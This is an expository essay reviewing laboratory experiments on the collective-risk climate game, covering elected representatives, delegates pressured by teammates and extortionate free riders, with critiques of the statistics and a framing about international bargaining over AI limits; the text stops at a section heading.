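# Representatives, teams and real negotiators in cooperation experiments, and what they say about bargaining over AI

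## The collective-risk game and the question of who plays it

Experimental economists study international cooperation by giving people small amounts of real money and a set of rules that copy some feature of a problem between states. The players usually sit at computers in a university laboratory, and the experimenter can change one rule at a time to see how behaviour responds. Many of these experiments model climate change, because every country gains when emissions fall but would rather that others did the cutting. Governments that bargain over limits on artificial intelligence (AI) may face a similar problem, since restraint helps everyone if enough states practise it, but each state that does so has to give something up.

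Most players in these experiments are students, each deciding alone and for their own earnings. Treaties aren't negotiated that way, so a smaller number of experiments have tested whether elected representatives, teams, climate negotiators, policymakers and legislators behave differently in the same kinds of games.

### The 2008 experiment

Much of this work goes back to Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008), in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*. In their collective-risk game, six students each receive €40. In each of ten rounds, every player puts €0, €2 or €4 into a common climate account. Players use nicknames, and after each round everyone sees what each nickname gave. If the account holds at least €120 after round ten, all six keep the money they have left. If it holds less, all six lose that money with a probability they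 know from the start. Contributions are not refunded in either case. According to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, a later study that reran the game, the money from successful groups paid for a climate advertisement in a national newspaper.

The fair share is €120 divided by six, or €20 per player. That is half the endowment, or €2 a round.

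Milinski and colleagues ran the game at three probabilities of loss. The success rates in the table are as reported in *Coordinating to Protect the Global Climate* (Tavoni, Dannenberg and Löschel, 2010), which describes an experiment based on the same design. The other columns are calculated.

| Probability of loss | Groups that met the target | Average earnings if nobody pays | Earnings if all pay the fair share | Most a purely selfish player would pay to save the group |
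|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 of 10 | €4 | €20 | €36 |
| 50% | 1 of 10 | €20 | €20 | €20 |
| 10% | 0 of 10 | €36 | €20 | €4 |

The last column follows from the others. At a 90% risk, a player who pays nothing and lets the group fail has a 10% chance of keeping €40, which is worth €4 on average. Paying any total below €36 leaves that player better off if it rescues the group. At a 10% risk, the same calculation gives a limit of €4 per player, or €24 for all six, so groups that failed there made a sensible choice. At a 50% risk, the players' limits add up to exactly the €120 needed.

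The 90% result is surprising because half the groups missed the target, even though the players knew the target and the risk, and success was worth five times as much as doing nothing. But ten groups per condition is a small sample. The 95% interval around five successes in ten runs from about 19% to 81%, and an exact test does not show a significant difference between five in ten and one in ten (p is about 0.14). The evidence for a difference between the 90% and 10% conditions is stronger.

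### One game at a 90% risk

Suppose that all six players pay €2 every round. The account reaches €120 and each of them goes home with €20.

If one player, A, pays only €10 in total and the other five stick to €20 each, the account stops at €110. Each of the five then has €20 left and a 90% chance of losing it, so each keeps €2 on average. If each of them adds another €2, the group reaches €120 and each keeps €18 for certain. The five do better by covering the gap, even if they resent it, and A keeps €30.

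If all six follow A's example, the account holds €60. Each player has a one-in-ten chance of keeping the remaining €30, an expected value of €3.

So everyone gains if the group meets the target, and each player gains by paying less than the fair share as long as somebody else makes up the difference. A's best choice depends on what A expects the others to do. If A is sure that they won't make up the difference, paying the full €20 is better, because it secures €20, while underpaying yields €3.

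A player can exploit this on purpose with an extortionate strategy, contributing a fixed fraction of what the others contribute so that they do best by making up the shortfall. The physicists William Press and Freeman Dyson derived these strategies in 2012 for a simpler two-player game. In *Climate extreme events and climate change are enforced by extortionate freeriders* (2025), Milinski and Innocenti looked for such strategies in the collective-risk game with 540 students at the University of Nottingham. They used the 2008 game with a 90% risk and stakes in pounds. In two of the three versions, every player also lost money in rounds 2, 4, 6 and 8 whenever the group was behind schedule. The loss was £1 each time in one version and rose from £1 to £16 in the other.

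These interim losses made no clear difference to the share of groups that met the final target. Milinski and Innocenti attribute this to the mix of people in each group. Of the 540 students, 190 paid less than the £20 fair share, and a player's first move predicted their total fairly well (rank correlations between 0.53 and 0.61). In the two versions with interim losses, more than half of the remaining players paid over £20 to fill the gap. When four or five of the six players in a group underpaid, the others could seldom fill it, though one group did because two players gave £40 and £28.

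The label "extortioner" is too broad. Milinski and Innocenti applied it after the fact to anyone who gave less than £20 in total, so it includes a student who lost track and gave £18 as well as one who set out to make others pay. They also suggest that this kind of extortion helps to explain why emissions keep rising, but the experiment cannot test that claim about governments and whole populations because all its players were Nottingham students.

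### Three other games

Researchers who compare students with professionals use three other games as well.

In a *public goods game*, each unit that a player contributes benefits everyone but costs the giver more than it returns to them. The Max Planck Society's *People don't put a high value on climate protection* describes a version in which the experimenter doubles all donations and divides the total equally. With six players, each euro contributed returns 2/6 of a euro, or about €0.33, to each player, a figure called the marginal per-capita return. The giver ends up €0.67 poorer and the group as a whole €1 richer, so a selfish player gives nothing. Every euro contributed to this game has the same effect. In the collective-risk game, a contribution does nothing for anyone's earnings if the account ends at €90, short of the €120 target, or if the target has already been met, but the last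 €2 needed to reach the target can protect the earnings of all six players.

The *prisoner's dilemma* has two players, who each cooperate or defect. Suppose both earn 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and leaves the cooperator with 0. Defecting then earns more whatever the other player does, so two selfish players end up with 1 each. The collective-risk game differs when the risk is high, because a player does better to pay their share if nobody else will cover it. Barrett and Dannenberg found in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012) that the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma again when the players do not know where the threshold lies.

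In the *ultimatum game*, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the proposal. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, but in experiments the most common proposal is an even split, and a proposer who demands two thirds or more has a good chance of being rejected. The game measures how much money people will give up to refuse a deal they find unfair.

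### A student in a laboratory and a delegate at a summit

Delegates differ from student participants as decision-makers in four ways. They act for others, who live with the result and may punish them for it. They are selected through election or a career in a ministry, whereas students answer a recruitment e-mail. They decide within a team and under a mandate from their capital, and they have negotiated before.

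No single type of experiment changes all four.

| Who plays | Acts for others | Selected for the role | Team or mandate | Professional experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, each alone | No | No | No | No |
| Students whom their group elects to represent it | Yes | Yes, by vote | No | No |
| Student delegates who hear from teammates | Yes | Varies | In part | No |
| Student teams with one joint decision | Shared | No | Team only | No |
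| Negotiators, officials or legislators, each alone | Usually no | Yes, by career or election | No | Yes |

The bottom row is easy to misread because people who choose a career also gain experience in it. If diplomats reject more low offers than students do, the job may have taught them to, or it may attract people who were already like that. Diplomats are also older and better paid. In *Types of experiments*, Collins reports a list of criteria by the economists Glenn Harrison and John List that separates the kind of people in the sample from the information they bring to the task.

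There is little evidence that professionals play closer to what selfish theory predicts than students do. Kessler and Vesterlund (2015), in *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments*, cite a review by Guillaume Fréchette of 13 studies in which both groups played standard laboratory games. He found only one in which the professionals came closer to the theory.

The game differs from real negotiations in other ways, regardless of who plays. Kessler and Vesterlund list five features that critics of laboratory work have singled out: scrutiny, anonymity, context, stakes and population. Of these, only population concerns who plays. A student playing under a nickname can give nothing without being identified, but voters at home can see what a minister concedes. Milinski told IPS News that cooperation falls as groups grow and that real climate negotiations are much more complicated than his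 game.

### Levels and effects

Results from students can carry over to another population in two senses. In a *transfer of levels*, the other population behaves as students do, for example by contributing as much. In a *transfer of effects*, a change in the rules moves the other population in the same direction as students, even if the levels differ.

Take some invented numbers for the average contribution per player in the collective-risk game.

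| Population | 50% risk | 90% risk | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | €14 | €20 | +€6 |
| Delegates, case 1 | €22 | €25 | +€3 |
| Delegates, case 2 | €14 | €12 | −€2 |

In case 1, delegates contribute more than students at both risk levels, but a higher risk raises contributions in both groups. In case 2, delegates contribute about as much as students at 50% risk, but a higher risk does not affect them the way it affects students. Someone who ran only the 50% version would report that delegates behave just like students, and would then get the wrong answer on whether a graver threat helps.

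A target makes results even more sensitive to small differences in contributions. Six players who give €20 each reach the target, while six who give €19 each raise only €114 and probably lose the money they kept. Two populations can therefore contribute almost the same amount and have very different success rates.

Kessler and Vesterlund distinguish quantitative external validity, where the size of an effect carries over from the laboratory to the world outside, from qualitative external validity, where its direction does. They treat behaviour as a function of many causes, one of which the experimenter varies. The size of that cause's effect carries over only if the effect is linear and does not depend on the other causes. The direction carries over if increasing the cause always changes behaviour in the same direction and no difference between the laboratory and the world outside reverses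 the effect. They argue that most experimenters claim only that the direction carries over, and they knew of no case in which any of the differences under debate had reversed it.

Success rates can differ a good deal even between groups of students. Tavoni and colleagues ran the 50% version with students in Magdeburg, and five of ten groups met the target, compared with one of ten in 2008. They fixed contributions in the first three rounds, so each player had paid €6 before making any choices. Stopping at that point was worth €17 on average and continuing to the fair share was worth €20, whereas the two were equal in the original game. That may explain the difference, although the students were also different and the samples were again tiny.

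In the same experiment, Tavoni and colleagues let some groups announce non-binding pledges, and the direction of this effect looks steadier. Among groups whose players had started out equal, 70% succeeded with pledges and 50% without. Where the fixed rounds had made half the group poorer than the rest, 60% succeeded with pledges and 20% without. With ten groups per condition, this evidence is suggestive at best.

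In *Testing the Waters* (2018), Snowberg and Yariv compared nearly the whole student body of a university with a representative sample of Americans and with workers on an online job marketplace. According to the American Economic Association's summary, campus laboratory experiments are generally reliable for broad insights into human behaviour. However, these samples represent the public, so the study offers little evidence about people who bargain for a living.

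The direction of a laboratory effect can also fail to hold in the field, and Kessler and Vesterlund report a case. In an all-pay auction everyone pays their bid, including the losers. In theory and in laboratory experiments, charities raised more money this way than by other methods, but in field studies they raised less. Everyone in the laboratory had to take part, whereas many potential donors in the field stayed away. Kessler and Vesterlund blame the model for leaving out the choice of whether to take part, and they do not count the case against laboratory methods. Even so, a charity that had relied on the laboratory result would have raised less money.

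The collective-risk game also leaves out the choice of whether to take part. All six players stay in the game until round ten, whether they are students or diplomats, whereas a state can stay away from the talks or refuse to sign.

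## Groups that elect representatives to a simulated climate summit

The students in the 2008 game had no voters to answer to. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (2016), Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues had some players elect a representative, who spent their money at a "summit" while they watched. The researchers recruited 630 undergraduates from the universities of Bonn, Hamburg, Göttingen, Kiel and Münster.

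### The design

Each group of 18 students split into six "countries" of three. Every student had €40, so a country had €120, and in each of ten rounds its representative put €0, €6 or €12 into the climate account. All 18 students saw what each representative gave. The target was €360, so the fair share was €60 per country, or €20 per student, as in 2008. Compatriots split whatever their country had left equally, but if the group missed the target, there was a 90% risk of losing that money.

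When a representative holds back €6, the representative and both compatriots gain €2 each. A student who plays alone and holds back €2 gains the same amount, so representatives have no extra personal incentive to hold back money. But their compatriots share the gain and can see the choice.

Milinski and colleagues compared the representatives with students who played for themselves in groups of six and of 18.

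| | Six players | 18 players | Six representatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Students | 90 | 270 | 270 |
| People who decide in each group | 6 | 18 | 6 |
| People with money at stake in each group | 6 | 18 | 18 |
| Money each decision-maker controls | €40 | €40 | €120 |
| Target | €120 | €360 | €360 |

Every group played three games in a row, with a new endowment each time and the same pseudonyms throughout. In game 1 the computer picked the representatives at random. After games 1 and 2 each country voted, and a majority could keep the representative or replace them with another member. When there was no majority, which happened in 9% of cases, the computer picked the winner at random.

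In 11 of the 15 groups, each member of a country also wrote a pledge of up to 500 characters before each vote, describing how they would play if elected. Only their compatriots could read it, and the winner did not have to keep it. Voters could therefore consider the pledges as well as the records of their own representative and the other five representatives.

### Success rates and contributions

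| Groups that met the target, out of 15 | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six players | 9 | 9 | 13 |
| 18 players | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Six representatives | 5 | 9 | 10 |

The figure of five for the representatives in game 1 comes from the 33% that Milinski and colleagues report. But they counted only four groups in which generous players covered everyone else's shortfall. In one of the 135 games nobody underpaid, so there was no shortfall to cover, which may explain the difference.

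In game 1, nine of the six-player groups (60%) and five of the representatives' groups (33%) met the target, a difference that is not statistically significant (exact test, p of about 0.27). The sums contributed are a more sensitive measure because they also reflect how far a group fell short. The representatives gave less than the six players in game 1 (p = 0.019). Over all three games, the representatives' groups contributed the least relative to their target, significantly less than the six-player groups (p = 0.006).

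Milinski and colleagues argue that groups with representatives contribute less because representatives who have to please an electorate risk losing the climate game to win the election. The timing doesn't fit this explanation well. The only single game in which the representatives gave significantly less than the six players was game 1, when nobody had voted yet and the representatives had been picked by chance. Their contributions rose after the first election (p = 0.026 from game 1 to game 2), and the treatments no longer differed significantly in games 2 and 3. If voters had lowered contributions by choosing stingy people, the gap should have opened after game 1.

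A weaker form of the argument could still be true. Representatives in game 1 may already have been playing for re-election, and students who had seen a game fail may have given more in game 2 no matter who represented them. Both effects would hide some of the harm done by the vote. But the clearest effect in the data came from putting a randomly chosen student in charge of other people's money. Milinski and colleagues suggest that the role itself makes people more competitive.

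Compatriots always watched the representatives in this experiment, so its results cannot separate the effect of acting for others from the effect of being watched. In *Delegation and public pressure in a threshold public goods game*, İriş, Lee and Tavoni (2019) later studied both delegation and mild pressure on delegates from their teammates.

### What the voters chose

Milinski and colleagues call players "selfish" if they give less than the fair share over a game, and "fair" otherwise. The proportion of selfish players was higher among representatives than in the six-player groups (p = 0.01). It was also higher than in the 18-player groups, but that difference was not quite significant (p = 0.06).

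Voters could judge candidates by their past contributions or by their pledges. The evidence for a selfish preference comes from one of these measures in the first election and from the other in the second.

| Election | Past contributions of the representatives whom voters kept | Selfish pledges among the winners |
|---|---|---|
| After game 1 | Lower than those of the representatives they replaced (p = 0.01) | More common than among all 18 students, but not significantly |
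| After game 2 | Lower, but not significantly | More common than among all 18 students (p = 0.007) |

All four comparisons point the same way, which is some evidence of an effect. But two of them could be due to chance, and Milinski and colleagues report about two dozen p-values in all, so about one would fall below 0.05 by chance even if there were no real effects.

Their accounts for a wider audience go further than the published results. Milinski (2015), in *Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game*, told a conference that representatives who paid less than the fair share were "increasingly dominating" the game, although the representatives' contributions rose between game 1 and game 2. According to the Max Planck Society's *Voters prefer to be represented by extortioners* (2016), players in most cases elected candidates who had promised less than the fair share. The published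 tests show only that such candidates were more common among the winners than among the students as a whole.

Students mostly voted for candidates whose pledges were like their own. Those who had written a selfish pledge gave 71.3% of their votes to candidates with selfish pledges and 10.1% to candidates with fair ones. Students with fair pledges gave 78.9% of their votes to fair candidates and 14.6% to selfish ones. The rest went to candidates the researchers could not classify as either. The ballot had a button beside each of the three pledges, so students could apparently vote for themselves, which may explain some of this agreement.

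Voting for candidates of one's own type doesn't by itself favour selfish candidates. If 40% of students are selfish, the share the Max Planck Society gives for the experiment, and each country elects someone from its majority type, selfish candidates win in about 35% of countries. That is less than their share of the students. For them to do better, either selfish pledges must have been more common than selfish play, or selfish candidates must have won more votes from fair voters than fair candidates won from selfish voters. Fair voters did vote for the other type slightly more often than selfish voters did.

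It is also unclear why students voted against fair representatives. Ten of the 15 groups missed the target in game 1. A student who lost everything after their representative had paid the full €60 had good reason to feel exploited, and may have wanted someone who would not let that happen again. But a student who wanted to exploit the other countries would have voted the same way.

Elected representatives generally kept their pledges. After both elections, those who had pledged to be selfish gave less in the next game than those who had pledged to be fair (p = 0.007 and p = 0.005). Selfish representatives who were re-elected stayed selfish in 34 of 42 cases.

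### The extortionate strategy

A voter who wants to keep as much money as possible needs the group to reach €360 with other countries paying most of it. Milinski and colleagues suspected that voters were looking for a representative who could achieve this, and their model shows that a strategy for doing so exists. The model extends Press and Dyson's work on the repeated prisoner's dilemma to the collective-risk game.

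A group of N players, each with an endowment E, must raise a target T or, with probability p, lose what they kept. One player uses the extortionate strategy, giving nothing in the first round and then, in each later round, a fixed fraction s of what the others gave on average in the round before. Because s is less than 1, the extortioner always gives less than the others.

Whatever the others do, the extortioner gives about s × y over the whole game, where y is the average total that each of them gives. If they double their payments, the extortioner's payments double too, and if they give nothing, the extortioner also gives nothing.

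The group reaches the target when the N − 1 others and the extortioner together have paid T:

(N − 1) × y + s × y = T, so y = T / (N − 1 + s)

If the others pay this much, each keeps E − T / (N − 1 + s) for certain. If they all pay nothing, the extortioner pays nothing either, the group fails, and each of them keeps E with probability 1 − p, which is worth (1 − p) × E on average. Stopping anywhere in between is worse than paying nothing, because it costs money and doesn't reduce the risk. So the others do best to reach the target as long as

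E − T / (N − 1 + s) ≥ (1 − p) × E

which rearranges to

s ≥ T / (pE) − (N − 1)

This is the lowest fraction the extortioner can offer if the others are to gain from filling the gap.

In the six-player game, N = 6, E = €40, T = €120 and p = 0.9, so the right-hand side is 120/36 − 5, or about −1.67, and any s from 0 upwards satisfies the condition. If the extortioner picks s = 0.5, each of the other five pays 120/5.5, or about €21.80, and keeps about €18.20. The extortioner pays about €10.90 and keeps €29.10. Each of the five ends up with about €1.80 less than under equal shares, but would have kept only €4 on average if they had refused.

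This strategy is harder to play than it sounds. The extortioner responds one round late, so the ratio is exact only if the others finish contributing by round nine. Students could also give only €0, €2 or €4 per round, so averaging €1.09 a round meant giving €2 in about half the rounds and nothing in the rest.

The condition becomes tighter as the risk falls. With N, E and T as before:

| Probability of loss | Lowest workable s | What the extortioner can get away with |
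|---|---|---|
| 90% | Below 0 | Any fraction, even paying nothing |
| 60% | 0 | Any fraction, even paying nothing |
| 55% | 0.45 | Paying at least 45% of the others' average |
| 50% | 1 | Nothing below an equal share |

Extortion therefore works when the others have a lot to lose. But the condition rules out little in this experiment, since the 90% row shows that someone who never pays anything, whatever the others do, also meets it.

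### A best reply for five people together

The model shows that reaching the target is the other players' best collective reply, but not that each of them should pay.

With an extortioner in the group, each player's best choice still depends on what the others will do. Suppose B, one of the other five players, expects the remaining four to give only €10 each. Even if B gave the whole €40, the five would raise €80, the extortioner would add about €8, and the total of €88 would miss the target. B should then keep the money and hope for the one-in-ten chance of not losing it. Paying €21.80 is B's best choice only if B believes that the other four will each pay about the same.

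In an 18-player group, a single extortioner with s = 0.5 would cost each of the 17 others only about 57 cents more than the fair share, less than in a group of six. Yet the 18-player groups were the least successful in game 3. Selfish players each gave less in these groups than in the groups of six (p = 0.02), which left a larger gap, and fair players did not pay significantly more where the gap was larger. Milinski and colleagues presume that people's behaviour is harder to steer in a larger group.

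The amount the other players must give to make up the shortfall also rises quickly with the number who hold back. If one player gives only €10, the other five must each give an extra €2. If two do, the remaining four must give €25 each, and if three do, the remaining three must give €30 each. If four do, the last two would have to give everything they have, so they do better to give up. Milinski and colleagues describe a group close to this limit, in which five students gave €80 between them and the sixth gave €22. She could have saved the group by giving all €40, but she would have kept nothing.

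### Whether the selfish players were extortioners

Milinski and colleagues looked for three signs of extortion: selfish players earn more than the others, the others make up the shortfall, and selfish players behave this way consistently.

Selfish players earned more than fair players in each game, including the games in which their group failed, and the gap grew from game 1 to game 3 (p = 0.046). Fair players also earned more as the games went on. They raised their contributions over the three games (p = 0.006), while selfish players did not (p = 0.66).

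Milinski and colleagues added up how far the selfish players in each group fell below the fair share and how far the fair players went above it. In 73 of the 135 games (54%), the surplus covered the deficit, and they conclude that selfish players drove the others to compensate in those games. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks because the fair shares add up to the target. Whenever some players underpay, the surplus covers the deficit if and only if the group reaches the target. The 54% is therefore the success rate, and it would be the same if the fair players had given extra for reasons unrelated to the selfish ones.

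A better sign is that fair representatives' contributions were unrelated to the number of selfish representatives in game 1 but rose with that number in game 3. This looks like learning, since the students had seen what happens when nobody makes up the shortfall.

Consistency does not settle the question either, because people who have no plan to exploit anyone can behave the same way. Economists who study public goods games have long known of "imperfect conditional cooperators", who give more when others do but never quite match them. Milinski and colleagues note that their selfish representatives resemble this type, since they raised their contributions over the ten rounds of game 3. An extortioner in the model also gives a fraction of what others give, so we can't distinguish the two from contributions alone.

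*Extortion* (Milinski, 2021) reviews an experiment with a stricter test. In a simulated company, one "double player" played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with each of two partners. The double player counted as an extortioner only if they cooperated at least 10% less than the partners and also played so that the partners gained by cooperating more. This label depends partly on how a player responds to others, whereas the 2016 cut-off depends only on the amount.

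Extortion worked less well in another experiment in the same review. Students unknowingly played 60 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a computer programmed to extort. The program always earned more than they did. They could have earned more by cooperating more, but many held back, which reduced their own earnings a little and the program's a lot. Milinski and colleagues think students gave in more readily in the climate game because resisting there put everything they still had at risk.

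### Whether extortion helps the climate

In 2016, Milinski and colleagues claimed, with a stated "hint of Machiavellian thinking", that extortion helps to prevent dangerous climate change. In a Max Planck Society statement that year, their co-author Jochem Marotzke applied the claim to the climate agreement of December 2015. He said that some countries had stonewalled and promised less than others, and that there would have been no agreement otherwise.

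The claim depends on comparing extortioners, as Milinski and colleagues do, with hypothetical selfish players who do not draw contributions out of the others. In the six-player example, each of the others has to pay €21.80 if the sixth player is an extortioner with s = 0.5, and €24 if the sixth player never pays, so they are better off with the extortioner. But if the sixth player were fair, the others would pay €20 each and have no gap to argue over. The experiment contains only one game without a selfish player, so it offers almost no evidence on how groups do without one.

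Nine years later, Milinski drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same game. In *Climate extreme events and climate change are enforced by extortionate freeriders*, he and Innocenti conclude that extortion lowered mitigation in all three versions they ran. Each group of six had, by chance, between zero and five underpayers. In two of the three versions, fair players clearly gave more when there were more underpayers, so the response described in the 2016 paper seems to exist. But the extra giving didn't make up for the underpayment, and across the three versions, groups with more underpayers missed the target more often (p < 0.02). Part of that link is arithmetic, since a group can't miss the target unless someone underpays, but it doesn't support the idea that underpayers help.

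In *‘Extortionate’ free riders undermine climate protection* (2026), a Max Planck Society statement on the later study, the researchers call for binding rules to limit free riding.

In the 2016 statement, Milinski also concluded that small summits work better ("G8 is better than G20"), because groups with six representatives met the target more often than groups of 18 in games 2 and 3. In game 3, however, ten groups with representatives met the target against seven groups of 18, and an exact test gives p of about 0.46. The experiment also never varied the number of representatives, which was six in every summit.

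The 2026 statement describes extortioners as a fixed type, about 40% of participants, whom nobody can discipline, but the evidence Milinski reviewed in 2021 doesn't fit this easily. In the simulated company, only one double player met the test for extortion when the partners were fixed, but almost half did when they could replace a partner every ten rounds. In a related experiment, pairs of students with equal chances tended to settle into generous play, but when one of them could win a bonus for coming out ahead, that player often turned to extortion and stuck with it. The students came from the same kind of pool, and their behaviour changed with the position they held. Elected office may have the same effect as that bonus, since representatives who get more for their country than others do have a better chance of keeping the job.

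## Delegates who hear from their teammates

In an experiment by İriş and colleagues, delegates held back even though they never faced a second vote, so wanting to keep the job can't be the only reason representatives do so. The experiment compared people who played for themselves with delegates who acted for others. In another condition, delegates also heard what those others wanted.

### The design

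İriş and colleagues recruited 224 undergraduates at Sogang University in South Korea in February 2013 and ran the game on paper. Each group consisted of four teams with 120 laboratory dollars each. The group had to raise 240, so the fair share was 60 per team, or half the endowment, as in the 2008 game. If the group fell short, every team risked losing 90% of what it had kept.

In each of six separate rounds, the teams announced non-binding pledges to one another and then contributed once. They learned the results only at the end of the session, when a random draw decided which round counted for payment. A delegate therefore could not respond to what another team had contributed, which rules out the extortionate strategy of the 2016 experiment.

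In rounds 1 to 3 the target was 240. In rounds 4 to 6 it was 190 or 290, with equal probability, and the teams had to contribute before they knew which. The risk of loss was 55%, 75% or 95%.

| | Solo players | Delegates without messages | Delegates with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Students | 32 | 96 | 96 |
| Members per team | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Where the teammates sit | – | In another room | Just behind the delegates |
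| Teammates' suggestions | – | Stay with the experimenters | Reach the delegate before each decision |

Teammates split their earnings equally. Solo players got a third as much real money per laboratory dollar as teams did, so each person had the same stake in all three conditions. Teammates also had the same information as their delegate. Under standard theory, a delegate therefore has no reason to decide differently from a solo player or to care about non-binding suggestions.

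Each team of three practised the game once among themselves, saw what each member gave, and elected a delegate for all six rounds by majority vote. The outcome of the vote was close to random. In a 2015 working paper on the same experiment, İriş and colleagues report that voting for oneself raised a student's chance of winning by 38 percentage points, and that having the middle number on the ballot raised it by about 18. Voters in the 2016 experiment could judge candidates by whole games and written pledges, so they could choose a type of representative, which these students could hardly do.

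### What the delegates gave

The table shows average contributions per team in laboratory dollars, next to what the teammates in the condition with messages suggested.

| Round | Target | Risk of loss | Delegates without messages | Delegates with messages | Teammates' average suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 | 75% | 39.3 | 35.3 | 39.0 |
| 2 | 240 | 55% | 21.5 | 19.2 | 25.5 |
| 3 | 240 | 95% | 52.9 | 49.6 | 49.3 |
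| 4 | 190 or 290 | 95% | 50.2 | 33.9 | 53.0 |
| 5 | 190 or 290 | 55% | 22.7 | 10.0 | 26.6 |
| 6 | 190 or 290 | 75% | 37.1 | 25.0 | 44.0 |
| All | | | 37.3 | 28.8 | 39.6 |

Solo players gave an average of about 41.6 over the six rounds, as calculated from the article's regression. A group of four solo players therefore raised about 166, a group of delegates without messages 149, and a group of delegates with messages 115. Groups of delegates without messages raised 17 less than solo players (standard error 19), which could easily be chance. Those with messages raised 51 less, a drop of nearly a third (standard error 18), which is significant at the 1% level.

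İriş and colleagues conclude that delegation alone does little and that delegation under public pressure lowers contributions. The evidence for the second conclusion is uneven. Their main regression compares each kind of delegate with solo players, but the effect of pressure is the difference between the two kinds of delegate. In rounds 1 to 3, this difference was only 2 to 4 dollars per team. In round 1, the only round that earlier play could not have influenced, it was about 16 dollars per group, with a standard error of roughly 27, calculated from the published estimates.

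In rounds 4 to 6 the gap widened to between 12 and 16 dollars per team. Uncertainty about the target may be the reason, since it lowered contributions significantly only among delegates who received messages. But the uncertain rounds came last in every session, after these delegates had read three rounds of suggestions with their teammates sitting behind them, and the design can't separate the effect of that experience from the effect of uncertainty.

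On average, the teammates suggested giving 39.6, close to what solo players gave. If the rules had required each delegate to give the average of the two suggestions, and the suggestions had stayed the same, groups would have raised about 158 instead of 115. The experiment didn't include such a rule, and one might change what people suggest.

It is also unclear whether the pressure came from the teammates' presence or their messages, because the two changed together. Presence alone may be enough. İriş and colleagues cite an experiment by the economists Gary Charness, Luca Rigotti and Aldo Rustichini (2007) in which a player's own group watched passively while the player made decisions. Being watched made players more aggressive in the prisoner's dilemma and more cooperative in a game where the two sides want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes.

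### The lower of the two suggestions

Each delegate in the condition with messages read two suggested contributions before deciding. İriş and colleagues estimated how the delegate's contribution varied with each suggestion, comparing each delegate only with themselves in other rounds. A one-dollar increase in the lower suggestion was associated with a 34-cent increase in the contribution (standard error 11.5 cents). A one-dollar increase in the higher suggestion was associated with a 14-cent increase (standard error 8.4 cents), which is not statistically significant.

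Suppose one teammate suggests 60 and the other 20. These estimates imply that the delegate gives about 6.8 laboratory dollars less if the lower suggestion falls to 0, but only 2.7 dollars less if the higher one falls to 40.

Simple counts show the same pattern. Of the 192 decisions these delegates made, 55% were closer to the lower suggestion and 21% to the higher one. In 93 cases at least one teammate suggested giving nothing, and in 63 of those (68%) the delegate gave nothing.

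In the condition without messages, teammates also wrote suggestions, but the delegates never saw them, and the suggestions were unrelated to what the delegates gave. So the link between suggestions and giving in the other condition doesn't arise merely because members of a team think alike.

The claim that delegates follow the lower suggestion *more* is weaker than the claim that they follow it, because the article tests each of the two weights against zero and not against each other. The gap between them is 21 cents, only about 1.4 times its standard error if the two estimates are independent. The lower suggestion's effect was also not significant in the rounds with an uncertain target, where contributions fell furthest behind. A footnote describes one estimate as a check on round 1 alone, but that estimate rests on the 99 decisions left after removing the 93 cases with a suggestion of zero.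 Round 1 has only 32 such decisions.

The delegates paid no detectable attention to the other teams' pledges. Gender, field of study and attitude to risk predicted contributions among solo players and delegates without messages, but not among delegates who received messages. İriş and colleagues think that a delegate who hears from teammates behaves less like an individual and more like an anonymous representative of the team. If that is right, choosing a generous person as delegate matters less when teammates can send messages.

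### The regret model

Delegates and teammates earn the same, so money alone can't explain why a teammate's suggestion would matter. The explanation İriş and colleagues develop most fully is that delegates anticipate regret. When the result comes out, a delegate will know both how the team did and how it would have done if the delegate had followed a teammate's advice.

In the model, a delegate who contributes C cares about

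expected money from C + the sum, over both teammates and all possible outcomes, of probability × R(money from C − money from the teammate's suggestion)

The function R turns a difference in money into a feeling. It is negative (regret) if the advice would have paid better, positive (rejoicing) if it would have paid worse, and zero if it would have paid the same. If R is a straight line, the feelings favor the same choice as the money, so they don't change the decision. They can change it when R gives large differences more than proportional weight.

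In round 1, for example, the target is 240 and the risk is 75%. One teammate suggests 60 and the other suggests 0. The delegate thinks there is a 60% chance that the other three teams will each pay 60.

| What happens | Probability | Team keeps if it gives 60 | Team keeps if it gives 0 | Advantage of giving 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The others pay their shares | 60% | 60 | 39 on average | −21 |
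| The others fall short and the loss occurs | 30% | 6 | 12 | +6 |
| The others fall short and the loss doesn't occur | 10% | 60 | 120 | +60 |

The 39 in the first row is the average value of keeping 120 when there is a 75% chance of losing nine tenths of it. The advantages in the last column, weighted by their probabilities, add up to −4.80, so a delegate who cares only about money gives 60.

Suppose the feelings grow with the square of the difference, a simple way to give large differences extra weight. The pull towards giving 60 is then 0.6 × 21², or about 265, and the pull towards giving nothing is 0.3 × 6² + 0.1 × 60², or about 371. Most of the second figure comes from the unlikely last row, where the team has wasted the 60 it paid, against a teammate's advice. If regret matters enough to this delegate to outweigh the 4.80 laboratory dollars, the team gives nothing.

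The delegate's choice therefore depends on how likely they think the others are to pay. If only money matters, giving 60 is worthwhile when the delegate puts that chance above 48%. If only squared regret matters, the chance has to be above 68%. The model concerns delegates whose estimates fall between these two figures, who would have paid if they had been playing for themselves.

Regret towards teammates does not explain the main finding as well as it first appears to. According to the 2015 working paper, a delegate whose teammates both suggest 60 has the same preferences as one whose teammates both suggest 0, and regret pushes both towards giving nothing. But actual delegates gave about 48 cents more for each extra dollar in their teammates' average suggestion. Something like a wish to conform must be part of the explanation. *Representation and Social Regret in Risk-Taking* (İriş, 2017)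 develops the idea of regret towards others more generally, and there it can make representatives either bolder or more cautious. The idea is hard to refute with a single experiment because its prediction depends on the payoffs.

İriş and colleagues also consider simpler explanations. Delegates may fear blame for wasting their teammates' money, or feel they owe something to the people who elected them. They may also reason that if one of their teammates wants to give nothing, the other delegates are probably reading similar messages, so a contribution would be wasted. The researchers did not measure regret or fear of blame, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

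### What changed between the working papers and the article

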